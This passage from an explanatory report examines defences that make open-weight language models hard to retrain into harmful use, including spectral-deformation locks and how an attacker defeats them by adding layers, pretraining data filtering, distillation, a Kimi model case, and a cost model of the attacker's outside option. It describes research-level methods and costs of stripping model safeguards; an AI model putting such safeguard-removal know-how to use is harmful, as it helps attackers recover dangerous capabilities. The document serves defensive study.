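while keeping the model's outputs the same. If M is one million, making the network twice as deep brings it down to 1,000, and three times as deep brings it down to 100. If retraining works whenever no singular value exceeds s, the extractor needs

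k = log M / log s

The extractor's work grows linearly with the amount of added network and logarithmically with the learner's multiplier M. With s = 100, raising M from a million to a trillion only increases k from 3 to 6. The learner also cannot raise M indefinitely, because the number formats commonly used for training only go up to about 10³⁸.

When the learner edited one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the extractor needed one extra layer to overcome a multiplier of 100,000, two for one million and three for one billion. The extractor had to add more when the learner edited every layer. On a language model with 360 million parameters, it had to make the edited model about 4, 6 and 10 times larger to overcome multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million. The required size grows faster than the logarithm of the multiplier because moderately large singular values in many layers compound.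 The theorem limits the largest singular value but does not guarantee that training will work once that value is small enough.

Each training step still required little memory and time. At a multiplier of ten million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Without SpecDef, the extractor could remove this model's safeguard in ten steps. If ten steps were still enough with SpecDef, the attack would take 75 seconds.

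Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing retraining in this way cannot provide security against capable attackers. They think it could help prevent accidents, such as a company removing a model's safeguards by mistake while adapting it. But SpecDef blocks all retraining, including harmless retraining, which is a main reason for publishing weights. They suggest that future versions might block training only on certain kinds of data.

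In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues compared the edit to the digital locks on copyrighted works, which the law protects against circumvention. Such a lock can be useful even if an expert can open it, provided that opening it has legal consequences.

The theorems concern edits that preserve the model's outputs and can slow retraining without limit, so they do not rule out a method that makes retraining, say, 50 times slower by changing what the model knows. Rosati and colleagues go further than the theorems and claim that their attack applies to any method that aims to maximise the time harmful training takes. They also consider it impractical to trap the extractor at a bad solution, because such traps are rare and hard to find. They say that moving the weights far from the extractor's target has worked poorly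 because a pretrained model is already close to most targets. They consider cryptography and secure hardware more promising.

### Never learning the material

A pretrained model is close to the extractor's target partly because it was trained on the relevant text. If the learner removes that text before training, the extractor starts further from the target. The theorems do not cover this case because the resulting model gives different answers.

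O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data in up to two stages. The first stage flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words. In the strictest version, the learner discarded all of them. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of them and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. On subjects other than biology, the resulting models did as well as models trained on unfiltered data.

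The filtered models also passed the test that Qi and colleagues proposed for telling removal from suppression. Retraining them on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve their scores on hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology documents to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

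The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The models had been trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. The result therefore shows that recovery takes more than 34 processor-hours, a modest amount of computation and far less than training a new model would take.

This resistance is hard to reconcile with the 126 steps in the table. The learning rates were similar (0.00002 and 0.00003), so they probably don't explain the difference, but the questions may explain some of it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP biosecurity questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. If Rosati and colleagues kept those questions, some of the rise to 60% could have come from better guessing.

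Filtering requires the learner to decide what to exclude before training begins. A learner with a finished model can try *distillation* after unlearning, which means suppressing the knowledge in that model and then training a new one to imitate its answers. The new model's weights never held the original knowledge, so there should be less for retraining to revive. But any trace that remains in the first model's answers can pass to the second, and the method requires another training run. The evidence is also limited. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues tested distillation in an earlier experiment on models of at most 500 million parameters, with attacks of at most 500 steps.

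Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, may be a real-world case. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this, because Anthropic's filters block answers to advanced hacking questions. If so, restricting Fable's answers also limited the capabilities that K3's weights acquired. This explanation is speculation based on an accusation, and K3 may have been weak at hacking for other reasons.

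Filtering may achieve little when it comes late or targets a skill, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot AI removed security data from the training that followed initial pretraining and from the reinforcement learning after that, but kept the general coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This lowered the model's hacking score only from 90.5% to 81.0%. Moonshot describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not affect anything K3 had already learned.

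Moonshot's hacking test gives the model the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to use the flaw to run code of its choice. The task relies heavily on the ability to read and debug code, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. Even without the security data, the model scored almost 48 points higher than K3. A specialist fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, which a filter can find, but the skill of exploiting software isn't contained in any similar set of documents.

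### The outside option

The outside option, or cheapest way to get the capability without attacking the restricted system, might be to use another company's model, train a new one, hire an expert or look the material up. The extractor pays the lower of the recovery cost C(θ) and the outside option's cost C₀:

min(C(θ), C₀)

Suppose an extractor could retrain an undefended model for $200. The table shows what the extractor would pay under three defences, first when the outside option costs $5,000 and then after a rival releases a model that lowers that cost to $500.

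| Cost of recovering the capability from the released model | Extractor pays when C₀ = $5,000 | Extractor pays when C₀ = $500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 (no defence) | $200 | $200 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $500 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

Before the rival's release, no defence can raise the extractor's cost by more than $4,800, so the million-dollar defence is worth no more than the $50,000 one. After the release, that limit falls to $300.

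The outside option can also determine whether the extractor attacks at all, as in the games with attack costs. If the capability is worth $4,000 to the extractor, the $50,000 defence initially deters it but the $3,000 defence does not. Once the outside option costs $500, no defence can deter the extractor.

The learner has to compare the extractor's options at the level of capability the extractor wants. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7% on the hacking test. Someone who needs only 80% can download it, so making K3.1 Pro harder to retrain would not raise their costs. DeepSeek's model may not be enough for someone who needs 90%, so the cost of retraining K3.1 Pro could still matter to them.

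According to Maier, Moonshot also justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models released at least three months earlier. Closed models are a poorer comparison because their providers can monitor users and refuse requests. If every developer of open models justified releases this way, the open outside option would keep improving along with the closed models, a few months behind.

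A defence that is worthless when one developer adopts it alone may be valuable if others adopt it too. Suppose two companies each publish a model that an extractor can retrain for $500, and every other route costs at least $50,000. If either company alone adopts a defence that raises the cost of retraining its model to $50,000, the extractor can still retrain the other company's model for $500. If both adopt it, the extractor's cost rises to $50,000.

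The type of knowledge also matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that can answer dangerous questions only with a search tool probably offers limited extra help, since a person could search without the model. That is reasonable for simple facts, but less so when the person would need the model's help to understand the documents. If a company's model is the only place where an outsider could find a private record, such as a patient's diagnosis, getting it without the model may be extremely hard or impossible, and a strong defence could be worth all the effort it takes.
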